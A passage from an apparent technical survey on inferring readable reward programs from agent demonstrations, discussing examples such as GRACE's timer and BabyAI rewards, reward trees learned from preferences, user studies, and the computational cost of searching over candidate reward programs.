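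### The Android timer

GRACE's program for setting a timer has names such as `goal_seconds` and `_timer_tab_selected`, so its purpose is clear without a separate list. It converts the request into digits, reads the digits on the screen, and pays 100 if they match. Otherwise it pays 0.2 for having the timer tab open, plus up to 0.7 for the share of the requested digits that the agent has entered correctly, counting from the left. For a request of five minutes, with the timer tab open, the rewards are:

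| Time on the screen | Reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing entered | 0.20 |
| 5 seconds | 0.43 |
| 50 seconds | 0.67 |
| 5 minutes | 100 |
| 50 minutes | 0.90 |

The middle rows make sense because someone typing 5, 0, 0 passes through 5 seconds and 50 seconds on the way to five minutes. The last row is a small flaw, since typing one zero too many earns more partial credit than stopping one zero short, though the difference is tiny compared with 100.

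According to a comment in the reward program, exact digits count as success "even if not started yet". The task's name in the benchmark, ClockTimerEntry, also suggests that entering the time is enough. Someone who wanted a running timer would see at once that this reward is wrong for them, whereas finding this out from training curves would be slow.

Reading the program also reveals an error that the reported tests would miss unless they included a duration written without numerals. The program searches the instruction for numerals and defaults to 60 seconds if it finds none, so if the user asks for "half an hour", it gives a reward of 100 for a one-minute timer.

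Editing the success condition takes more care than reading it. The program includes a helper that detects a running timer by its Pause button. An edit that uses this helper to require a running timer as well as the right digits would also have to record that the digits had appeared earlier, because one second after the start the screen shows 4:59 and a test of the current digits fails. GRACE's programs can do this because they store information between steps.

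A person can also use the program to prove that any run that reaches the right digits earns more than any run that doesn't. A step without the right digits earns between 0 and 0.99, and the training episodes last 20 steps, so a run that never reaches the right digits earns at most 19.8. Any run that reaches them earns at least 100. Zhou and Li's symbolic constraints impose conditions of this kind before the search, while here a person can check one afterwards. The proof covers only digits that the program recognises, so it doesn't rule out the mistake with "half an hour".

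### A wrong colour code in BabyAI

BabyAI's grid represents colours as numbers, and an early GRACE program had a mistake in its colour table. It listed yellow as 3, while the corrected table lists purple as 3 and yellow as 4. With the first table, an instruction to go to the yellow ball would make the program look for a purple one.

Execution traces, the records of misjudged states and their rewards that the search shows to the language model, revealed the mistake. The model corrected the table and added boxes to the objects the program could recognise. A person could have made the same one-line correction, but they would have needed the traces or BabyAI's own colour table to notice the problem, because `"yellow": 3` looks as plausible as `"yellow": 4`.

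Comparing versions can also show how the definition of success changed. In another BabyAI program, an early version gave a reward of 100 when the agent was next to the target, and also when no matching object remained on the grid, assuming the agent had picked it up. A later version gave it only if the target was directly in front of the agent. A reader needs to know the task to decide which definition fits it. For example, someone who didn't know that order matters in OpenTwoDoors, a task GRACE sometimes inferred incorrectly, would have no reason to object to a program that ignores order.

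### Names, length and shaping

The timer program has more than 200 lines and the PixelCopter program has eleven, but the timer program is easier to understand. Its functions' names let a reader find the success test, check it, and leave the text-parsing functions for later. The length still makes errors easier to miss, because a quick reader would not look in the text-parsing functions, and one of them contains the error with "half an hour".

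A reward program is also easier to understand when it separates shaping from success. In the timer program, partial credit stays below 1 and the reward for success is 100, so a reader can identify the program's goal without judging each bonus. The proof about failed runs follows from the same gap. GRACE's Hopper reward has no success test. It adds penalties on eight features to a term for a ninth that can be positive or negative, and the code does not distinguish the goal from the shaping.

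GRACE's BabyAI reward is always higher for success than for failure, but an agent can still increase its reward by waiting beside the target before finishing.

If a reward mixes the two, a person may be able to separate them afterwards. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) convert a learned reward into a simpler, equivalent one before displaying it, and report that the result is often significantly easier to understand. The same idea would help with evolved formulas. For example, an automatic simplifier given the range of each input could have reduced the PixelCopter program to one line.

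### Reward trees learned from preferences

The nearest comparison is reward trees, which researchers fit to people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. These trees have the same form as FIRL's nested `if` statements, and *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) notes that a person can trace every reward through a series of decisions.

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, collected preferences from 62 people on four tasks. In one, a car had to reach a goal, but the trained cars sometimes just drove straight ahead. The reason was visible in the reward tree, which gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal but also penalised leaving a narrow corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. The cars in the recordings always started facing right, and most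 of those that reached the goal had driven forward, so the learned reward included staying in the corridor as part of the aim.

In another task, where labels came from the true reward, the tree gave its highest reward where the horizontal position was at least 7.95 and the vertical position at least 8.06. The true boundaries were both 8. A reader can compare these values because each threshold applies to a named quantity.

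Bewley and Lecue already knew from the cars' behaviour that something was wrong, but Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, found faults before training any agent. In one of their tasks, CartPole, a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track. In the recordings, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The learned tree had three questions and four leaves, and plots of the questions showed that its decisions depended mostly on the pole's angle, with no clear limit on the cart's position.

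They then trained agents on the tree, on a neural reward learned from the same preferences, and on the true reward. The table gives average scores out of 200. The "soft" version of the tree averages over all its leaves, weighted by probability, while the "single path" version uses only the most probable leaf.

| Reward used for training | Starting near the centre | Starting near the edge |
|---|---|---|
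| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, soft | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, single path | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

The neural reward had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown had to train agents on it to find out. CartPole is a rather easy test of whether reading a tree reveals its faults, since they knew the true rule and expected the recordings to mislead the tree. Their result on the Atari game Beam Rider is more convincing. The tree for that game gave high reward when the agent seemed about to hit an enemy ship and none once it had hit one. A yellow flash accompanies both a hit and the loss of a life, and the tree had apparently confused the two. Agents trained on this reward hid at the side of the screen and never fired.

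The benefits shrank as the trees grew. Kalra and Brown found a depth-4 tree for recognising the digits 0 to 9 hard to follow. Agents trained on its soft output earned 97.3% of the best possible return, compared with 92.9% for those trained on its single-path output, which is the one a reader can trace. They suggest that single-path rewards may be too sparse on complex tasks, so a reward that is easier to learn from may be harder to read. They leave repairing a faulty tree to future work, so their results concern only finding errors.

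### Tests with human readers

In both tree papers, the readers were the researchers. A controlled test would give people either a reward program or a neural reward with the usual visualisations, and compare how well each group predicts the reward's values, finds planted errors and corrects them. No published study seems to have done this with reward programs inferred from trajectories.

Neural reward functions are hard to inspect. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency methods, which highlight the inputs that most affect a network's output. They found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment, and that existing tools often highlighted irrelevant changes in reward. These findings support looking for alternatives, but the study didn't measure how much better people understand rewards written as code.

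The closest controlled evidence on reading is less encouraging. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of short, hand-written rewards and asked which reward in each pair better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The rewards were weighted sums of hunger and thirst for Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world that Niekum had used. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on that reward did better at the task than agents trained on the other.

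| Information given | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.65 |
| Rewards and an alignment score | 0.93 |
| Rewards, alignment score and plot | 0.95 |

All participants could also consult the expert's ranking and video clips. With the rewards alone, 55% of them still did no better than chance. Three got perfect scores, so the task was possible, but one participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

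The alignment score measures how far the reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with the expert's. In an example from the paper, safe driving earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A driver who crashes 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A reader can easily see the three rewards, but has to calculate this average to find that the reward ranks the risky driver above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

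Muslimani and colleagues generated the expert's ranking from the task's own score, which also determined which choices were correct. This gave the alignment score an advantage that a real expert's opinions might not. The study didn't include neural rewards, but the alignment score, the aid that helped most, needs only a reward's values on some trajectories, so it would work equally well for them. Such a score may be more useful than readable code for choosing a reward that trains good agents.

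Other studies test related skills. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants looked at a decision tree for the game MsPacman and predicted its action. This tests prediction by reading, but the tree describes a policy, not a reward, and the study has no second model for comparison. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) examine whether explanations help people teach a robot a better reward. In the first, the robot names a feature that its reward leaves underspecified, such as distance from a laptop, before it asks for a new demonstration. This tests whether people can correct a reward by giving more demonstrations rather than by editing its code.

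Researchers also lack a standard way to measure how well people understand a reward function. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reviewed earlier studies and found no comprehensive method for measuring this. Some of those studies relied on participants' ratings of how helpful an explanation was. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains a reward function by showing how the total reward changes between two similar trajectories. The paper finds that these comparisons are informative but not enough to understand the reward function perfectly, and it leaves testing them with people to future work.

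### Whether the reward exists inside the agent

Kalra and Brown argue that explaining a policy shows only what triggers an action, while a reward shows why the agent takes it. One objection is that an inferred reward is fitted to the agent's behaviour, so it may describe what the agent does without corresponding to anything inside it.

A reward program can be useful for training agents even if the demonstrator doesn't compute those rewards, as GRACE's experiments show. The BabyAI demonstrator was a scripted bot that solves the levels with a fixed algorithm. It doesn't need to calculate 1/(1 + d) or give itself a reward of 100 for facing a ball. GRACE's rewards were still good enough to train new agents to do many of the same tasks.

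The comments in the Hopper program justify its penalties by differences between "expert" and "learner" states, where the learners are the agents that GRACE trained during the search. A different set of learners could have led to different penalties for the same demonstrator. At least some of the program therefore describes how the demonstrator's recordings differ from the learners' recordings.

A researcher can test whether a reward predicts a demonstrator's behaviour in new situations, as with the coin in cell 2, without knowing how the demonstrator works. They can also find errors in the program, edit it and prove things about it, and all of this applies to the reward that a new agent receives when trained with the program. But editing the program doesn't change the original demonstrator, and a proof that the program never rewards some action doesn't guarantee that the demonstrator will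 avoid it.

The distinction matters for predicting what a trained network will do in untested situations. Suppose one agent plans a route to the ball and another has memorised routes for a hundred mazes. Recordings from those mazes could support the same reward program for both, but only the first agent would cope with a new maze. To tell which kind an agent is without running it in a new maze, a researcher would need evidence from inside the network. They could look for activity that tracks the ball's position, change it to represent a different position, and check whether the agent heads there. A readable reward program would help by giving the researcher a short list of quantities to look for.

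## How the cost of search grows with program length and environment

A person can read a reward program only after a search has found it, and the cost of finding it has two factors:

total cost = number of candidates tried × cost of scoring one

Allowing longer programs increases the number of candidates to try. A more complicated environment also increases that number, because programs can refer to more quantities, and it makes it harder to work out what an agent would do under each candidate.

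### Counting expressions

Take a grammar in which every operator joins two things, as + and × do. An expression with n operators has n + 1 inputs, so its program length is 2n + 1 symbols. With b kinds of operator and k inputs to choose from, the number of expressions is

Catalan(n) · bⁿ · kⁿ⁺¹

The Catalan number counts the ways to place the brackets. With two operators there are two ways, (x + y) + z and x + (y + z). With three there are five, and with four there are 14. Each bracketing has b choices for every operator and k for every input. The table uses four operators, eight inputs and an assumed scoring time of one second.

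| Operators | Symbols | Expressions | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 256 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 5 | 16,384 | 4.6 hours |
| 3 | 7 | 1,310,720 | 15 days |
| 4 | 9 | 117,440,512 | 3.7 years |

Going from three operators to four multiplies the count by about 90, so a computer 100 times faster can handle roughly one more operator in the same time.

The Door-Key reward from the first section takes fifteen symbols in arithmetic notation: seven operators, four variables and four constants. Even if the four correct constants were known, the grammar would contain about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ expressions of that length. Scoring them at one second each would take 3.7 million years.

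The formula overstates the number of different rewards, because x + y and y + x are the same function, and x − x is zero for every x. With the four arithmetic operators, the 256 one-operator expressions represent only 186 different functions. A search can skip duplicates that it recognises. But the formula also leaves out constants that were not supplied in advance. Adding ten possible constants raises k from 8 to 18 and multiplies the three-operator count by about 26.

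### Symbolic regression is NP-hard

*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) gives evidence that no algorithm can efficiently find the right formula in every case, even one designed to try fewer formulas. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) reports that the earlier proof of NP-hardness relies on the *unbounded subset sum* problem, which asks whether some numbers, each used as often as needed, can add up to a target. A grammar that allows only addition shows the connection. Suppose the data consist of one example with inputs 6, 9 and 20 and a target of 44. Adding the third input to four copies of the first gives an exact fit, since 20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 44. If the target is 43, no formula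 fits. A method that could always find an exact formula when one exists would therefore solve every unbounded subset sum problem. The 2024 paper argues that this proof has a limitation and offers another, which represents the space of expressions as a graph of symbols.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so the reward behind a particular set of recordings may still be easy to find. With numbers as small as 6, 9 and 20, a computer can list all the totals up to 44 almost instantly. The result also concerns formulas whose size can grow with the problem. If a researcher allows at most three operators, the number of candidates grows polynomially, as the fourth power of k, though there may still be too many to search. A good approximation may also be useful even if finding the best formula is infeasible.

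The theorem applies most directly to the two-stage method that fits a formula to a neural reward, because that is symbolic regression. Someone with only trajectories has no reward values to fit. Searching with only trajectories is easier in one way, because many rewards explain the same behaviour and any of them will score well, but scoring each candidate can take far more computation.

### Adding one variable to the environment

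A search can score each candidate reward function by planning with it. A standard planning method for small environments is *value iteration*, which calculates the total reward an agent can expect from each state onwards. The algorithm starts every value at zero and sweeps through the states repeatedly. In each state, it adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the state the action leads to, and keeps the highest total.

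On an empty eight-by-eight grid with four possible moves, one sweep covers 64 states and takes 256 calculations. If the only reward is in a corner, its effect spreads by one cell per sweep. The opposite corner is 14 moves away, so its value is correct after 14 sweeps, or 3,584 calculations, which a computer can do in milliseconds.

If the environment also has a box that the agent can push, the state has to include the box's cell as well as the agent's. The two can't be in the same cell, so there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 states, and each sweep takes 63 times as much computation. The algorithm may also need more sweeps, because pushing a box into place takes more moves than walking to a corner. A second box would multiply the number of states by another 62.

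The box's position is also a new input for the grammar. If k rises from 8 to 9, the number of three-operator expressions rises by 60%, to 2,099,520. Scoring them all by value iteration therefore takes about 100 times as much computation as before, even if the demonstrator ignores the box.

Extra inputs may slow a search less if it doesn't try every expression. Doubling k multiplies the number of three-operator expressions by 16, but Niekum found that up to four irrelevant variables slowed his evolutionary search relatively little.

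Researchers can't list every state of a robot with continuous joint angles, as value iteration requires, so they train an agent by reinforcement learning instead. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) reports how long this takes for each candidate reward. Its system, ARBO, uses a language model to design rewards for tasks with a known score and trains a new policy to evaluate each reward. The table shows the average times for traffic signal control, with 40 simulated training episodes per candidate.

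| Road network | Intersections | Numbers in the observation | Minutes per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, single intersection | 1 | 40 | 9 |
| Cologne, corridor | 8 | 165 | 22 |
| Ingolstadt, district | 7 | 290 | 28 |
| Synthetic four-by-four grid | 16 | 960 | 61 |

The observation grows 24-fold from the first network to the last, but training time grows only about sevenfold. Reinforcement learning avoids the explosive growth in computation that value iteration faces because it doesn't visit every state. However, the number of episodes was fixed, so the times don't show how much training the larger networks would need to reach an equally good policy.

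Robot tasks took longer. For ten tasks with a pair of simulated hands, the average time ranged from 23 minutes for grasping and placing an object to 134 minutes for a task with a kettle. At one hour per candidate, scoring just the 16,384 two-operator expressions would take almost two years.

### Limits on depth and structure

The simplest way to reduce the number of candidates is to limit their size. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* restricts its evolved trees to three layers, but this still leaves far too many to try them all. Seven of its 17 operators take exactly two arguments. A full three-layer tree of these has seven operators and eight inputs, so for PixelCopter's eight variables there are 7⁷ × 8⁸, or about 14 trillion, such trees. The true number must be larger, because the paper's PixelCopter reward nests as many as ten operations, so a "layer" can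 contain several operators.

A depth limit excludes rewards that need more depth, and whether a reward needs it can depend on how somebody arranges the tests. The Door-Key tree in the first section has four layers of operators: three nested `if` tests and an `and`. A search limited to three layers could still express it by testing for `drop_key` first:

```
if drop_key:
    if door_locked: -1
    else: -0.1
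else:
    if reach_goal: 10
    else:
        if unlock_door: 2
        else: -0.1
```

This version is one symbol longer but one layer shallower. With two layers, the grammar couldn't express the reward at all.

Sketches narrow the search further by fixing the program's structure. If each of the five holes in Zhou and Li's Door-Key sketch could take ten values, there would be 100,000 ways to complete it. If all 161,051 sketches in the earlier count also had five such holes, there would be about 16 billion ways to complete them. However, the search can't correct the structure if the sketch gets it wrong.

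### Scoring without planning

A discriminator score only requires running a candidate over stored steps. If this takes a thousandth of a second instead of one second, scoring every four-operator expression takes 33 hours instead of 3.7 years. Five operators would still take about 130 days. Scoring a thousand times faster therefore allows only one or two more operators.

The score that takes less compute also doesn't test how an agent trained on the reward would behave, so Sapora and colleagues still train an agent once per round on MuJoCo.

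Scoring is easier still when the data include the rewards themselves. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write short programs that describe an environment whose full state the agent can't see. In the Tiger problem, for example, an agent listens for unreliable clues about which of two doors hides a tiger, then chooses a door. Four separate programs describe where the tiger may be at the start, what each action changes, what the agent hears, and what reward it receives.

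The system starts with ten human demonstrations and scores a program by *coverage*, the share of recorded outcomes to which it gives a probability above zero. The language model then repairs programs using examples they failed to cover. Each of the four programs has its own score, so the number of tests is the sum of their candidate counts rather than the product. If each had 1,000 candidates, scoring them separately would take 4,000 tests, whereas testing every combination would take a trillion.

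Scoring a reward program this way requires recorded rewards, although the paper lists only states, actions and observations as the contents of a demonstration. The method also makes no assumption about the quality of the demonstrations, which would not be possible in IRL because the demonstrator's choices are the only evidence about the reward there.

Recorded rewards also have gaps. In the MiniGrid experiments, the demonstrators avoided lava, so a version of the system that learned only from demonstrations didn't learn that lava was deadly and walked into it. A version that learned only from its own exploration rarely learned what the key was for. The full system used both sources and did better than either version in most environments.

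### Cheap tests before expensive ones

A search can also screen candidates with faster tests before running slower ones. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rewards, a rough test takes one second, and full training takes an hour. Training all of them takes 1,000 hours. Running the rough test on all of them and training only the top 20 takes a little over 20 hours, but if the rough test ranks the best reward 21st, the search discards it without full training.

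Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, use this approach to design rewards for a robot that has to cross a crowd of up to 20 people. A language model writes eight rewards and revises them in three stages:

1. For ten generations, the system tests the rewards on stored trajectories without training anything. Fixed rules rank the trajectories by success, progress and collisions, and a reward scores well if its totals give a similar ranking.
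2. For 16 rounds, it trains a small policy on each reward for 8,000 steps. The language model revises the reward after seeing measures such as the success rate and the travel time.
3. For three rounds, it trains a full policy on each reward for 10 million steps.

The third stage accounts for 240 million of the 241 million training steps. Full training in all 29 rounds would have taken 2.32 billion steps, so limiting it to the three rounds of the third stage saves about 90%. Zhao and colleagues write that only a small subset of rewards reaches full training, but in their algorithm all eight do.

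EvoNav's search took 9.2 GPU hours, compared with 36 for CARD, an earlier method that filters rewards before full training. EvoNav used ten times as many language model tokens, but these cost 21 cents. The table shows how policies performed in the harder version of the task after each stage, compared with a policy trained on a hand-designed reward.

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
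| Designed by hand | 89.35% | 7.88% | 2.77% |
| After stage 1 | 90.11% | 7.60% | 2.60% |
| After stages 1 and 2 | 92.93% | 5.85% | 1.35% |
| After all three stages | 93.22% | 4.47% | 2.31% |

The second stage produced most of the improvement in success, using less than half a percent of the training steps. The third stage reduced collisions but increased timeouts, so it is unclear how worthwhile the extra training was.

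The method assumes that rewards that do well in low-compute tests also do well after full training. Zhao and colleagues report checking this with rank correlations between the stages, but they give no values. Instead, they show that the distributions of performance look similar. This is weak evidence, because the distributions would be identical even if two stages gave eight rewards the same set of scores in opposite orders.

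Short training runs also favour rewards that give frequent feedback. An agent may learn nothing in 8,000 steps from a reward it receives only at the goal, even if that reward describes the task perfectly. This matters little when designing rewards, where ease of learning is part of the aim, but it would bias inference, since the demonstrator's reward may well have been sparse.

EvoNav's rules and measures require the researcher to know what success looks like. A researcher who has only demonstrations could instead use a discriminator score, then do short training runs and compare the resulting trajectories with the demonstrations.

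### Trying the most probable programs first

Suppose a search tries programs from most to least probable under the prior, and the correct one has probability p. Every program tried before it has a probability of at least p. Because the probabilities add up to no more than 1, at most 1/p programs can have a probability that high, so the correct program is among the first 1/p tried. If p is 1/2,000, the search needs at most 2,000 candidates, even if the grammar allows trillions.

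Language models sample programs instead of listing them in order, so they can produce the same program more than once. If each independent sample has probability p of being the correct program, the chance of drawing it at least once in 1/p samples is about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3/p samples.

A proposer with a bad prior can make the search slower than using no proposer at all. A search that treats all 1,310,720 three-operator expressions as equally probable will find the correct one within 1,310,720 tries. If a language model gives that expression a probability of one in a billion, trying programs in the model's order could take up to a billion tries. The CoinRun agents' "move right" could be a reward to which a model gives too low a probability.

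Even with a good proposer, the number of candidates a search must try can grow exponentially with program length. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each rule of a reward right, independently of the others, its chance of getting every rule right is 1/16 for four rules, 1/1,024 for ten, and about one in a million for 20. The expected number of candidates doubles with each added rule, which is much slower growth than a factor of 90 per operator.

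Revision can avoid this growth if the score improves whenever the model corrects a rule. With ten rules, the model would need about two attempts per rule, or 20 in total, instead of about 1,000 attempts at the whole program. This may explain how GRACE can produce a reward function over 200 lines long. But sometimes a missing rule doesn't affect the score, as with the order of the doors in OpenTwoDoors.

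ARBO offers evidence that better proposals can reduce the number of candidates a search needs. Most earlier systems show the language model only a few past rewards, chosen by a fixed rule. In tests of one such system on seven tasks, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. ARBO instead lets the model search the full record of past rewards, training curves and error messages before it writes the next batch.

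With 128 candidates per task, ARBO's best rewards had an average success rate of 0.918 on the ten two-handed robot tasks. Eureka, the best of the five systems that Li and colleagues compared it with, averaged 0.792. On easy, medium and hard tasks alike, ARBO's average after 64 candidates was already higher than any other system's final average.

To achieve this improvement, ARBO's language model processed about 199,000 tokens per candidate, about 27 times as many as Eureka's. The extra processing is worthwhile when training takes an hour, but would be wasteful if scoring took a millisecond. On the traffic tasks, where the environment gives feedback at every step, ARBO did no better than the simpler systems. It also gained almost nothing with a weaker language model that doesn't reason before answering, as one would expect if the proposer's prior matters.

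### Reported budgets

The papers measure their budgets in different units and use different signals to score a reward.

| Method | What the score uses | Reported budget |
|---|---|---|
| LISR on MuJoCo | The environment's total score for each episode | 50 learners, trees with three layers, 150 million frames |
| GRACE on MuJoCo | The demonstrator's states and other agents' states | About 2,000 language model calls per task |
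| Curtis and colleagues | Recorded outcomes, including rewards | Ten demonstrations, then ten episodes of the agent's own experience |
| ARBO | A known task score | 128 candidates per task, or 72 for walking robots, at 9 to 134 minutes each |
| EvoNav | Known measures of navigation | Eight rewards revised over 29 rounds, 9.2 GPU hours |

GRACE is the only one of the five that infers a reward from behaviour alone. Its 2,000 calls would cover 0.15% of the three-operator expressions in the first table, and its programs are far longer than those expressions. It must therefore rely mostly on the language model's prior and the feedback on mistakes to find them.

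A population of 20 over 100 generations would account for about 2,000 calls in a single search. But on MuJoCo, Sapora and colleagues added new trajectories ten times, so the rounds probably shared those 100 generations or often needed little further search. The number of calls excludes the compute used to train an agent in each round.

LISR's 150 million frames come to about 3 million per learner, if all 50 learners acted equally often. The shared replay buffer makes this possible. Sheikh and colleagues still describe the search for a reward as the main bottleneck. They suggest replacing evolution with a tree search and stopping once it finds a reasonably good reward.

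ARBO's budget is only 128 candidates per task, but training each one took about an hour on average across the ten robot-hand tasks. A full search on one of these tasks therefore takes roughly 128 hours of training, although ARBO can train several candidates at once.

### Inferring the policy instead

Another way to avoid planning is to infer what the agent does instead of what it wants. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this with the ROTE method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. They argue that people often follow simple routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, which an observer can predict without knowing where they are going.

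ROTE gives a language model a record of an agent's observations and actions and asks for many short Python programs that could have produced the actions. Each program is a policy that takes an observation and returns an action. ROTE then weights the programs by how well they match the record, with a prior that favours shorter ones. Each program gives probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and splits ε equally among the others. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the most probable programs and combines their predictions by weight.

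Suppose there are five actions and ε is 0.1. Each correct prediction then multiplies a program's probability by 0.9, and each incorrect one multiplies it by 0.025, a factor 36 times smaller. Over ten steps, a program with nine correct predictions is 36³, or about 47,000, times as probable as one of the same length with six.

Inferring goals usually takes more computation because the observer has to work out what an agent would do for each possible goal. If the goal in the grid with the box could be any of 64 cells, the observer might have to run value iteration 64 times. With ROTE, the observer only runs each program once per step.

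Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world and a simulated household. They report that it predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives, including a method that infers goals by planning, and that it matched people at predicting other people's actions. Some of the grid-world agents were hand-written state machines, which suit a method that looks for programs, but the tests also included recordings of people and agents controlled by language models.

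Without a reward, an observer can't tell which outcomes the agent prefers, and a program such as "walk right until you reach the coin" fails if someone moves the coin to the left. A reward also makes it possible to train an agent to outperform the demonstrator, while a copied policy repeats the demonstrator's mistakes or treats them as random noise.

A policy program can avoid some of these problems by including a goal and a method for planning towards it. Several of the hand-written agents in the grid world did this, using a standard route-finding algorithm to search for coloured blocks. But then the program has to do the planning, which brings back some of the computation.

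A policy can also be a longer program than a reward, as in the maze example. Inferring the policy instead of the reward then reduces the compute needed to score each candidate but increases the number of candidates. ROTE should therefore have the greatest advantage when the agent follows a simple routine, and the least when a simple goal produces complicated behaviour.

### Missing measurements

None of these papers plots the amount of search needed against the length of the correct reward program. GRACE plots fitness against the number of generations, and ARBO plots the best task score against the number of candidates, but neither varies the length of the correct program.

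The nearest measurement is for temporal formulas. In tests by Shah and colleagues, raising TempLogIn's limit from three clauses to five made the search take at least 43 times as long. This is consistent with exponential growth, but two data points, one of them only a lower bound, aren't enough to establish how search time grows.

A direct and fairly simple test would be to write rewards with three, five, seven and nine symbols in one grammar, train a demonstrator on each, and count how many candidates a search tries before it recovers the reward. Repeating this with irrelevant objects in the environment would separate the effect of program length from that of the environment. To test whether language models avoid the exponential growth, the rewards should include some that people would be unlikely to write, since a model may recover a short, familiar reward only because it already assigns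 that reward a high probability.
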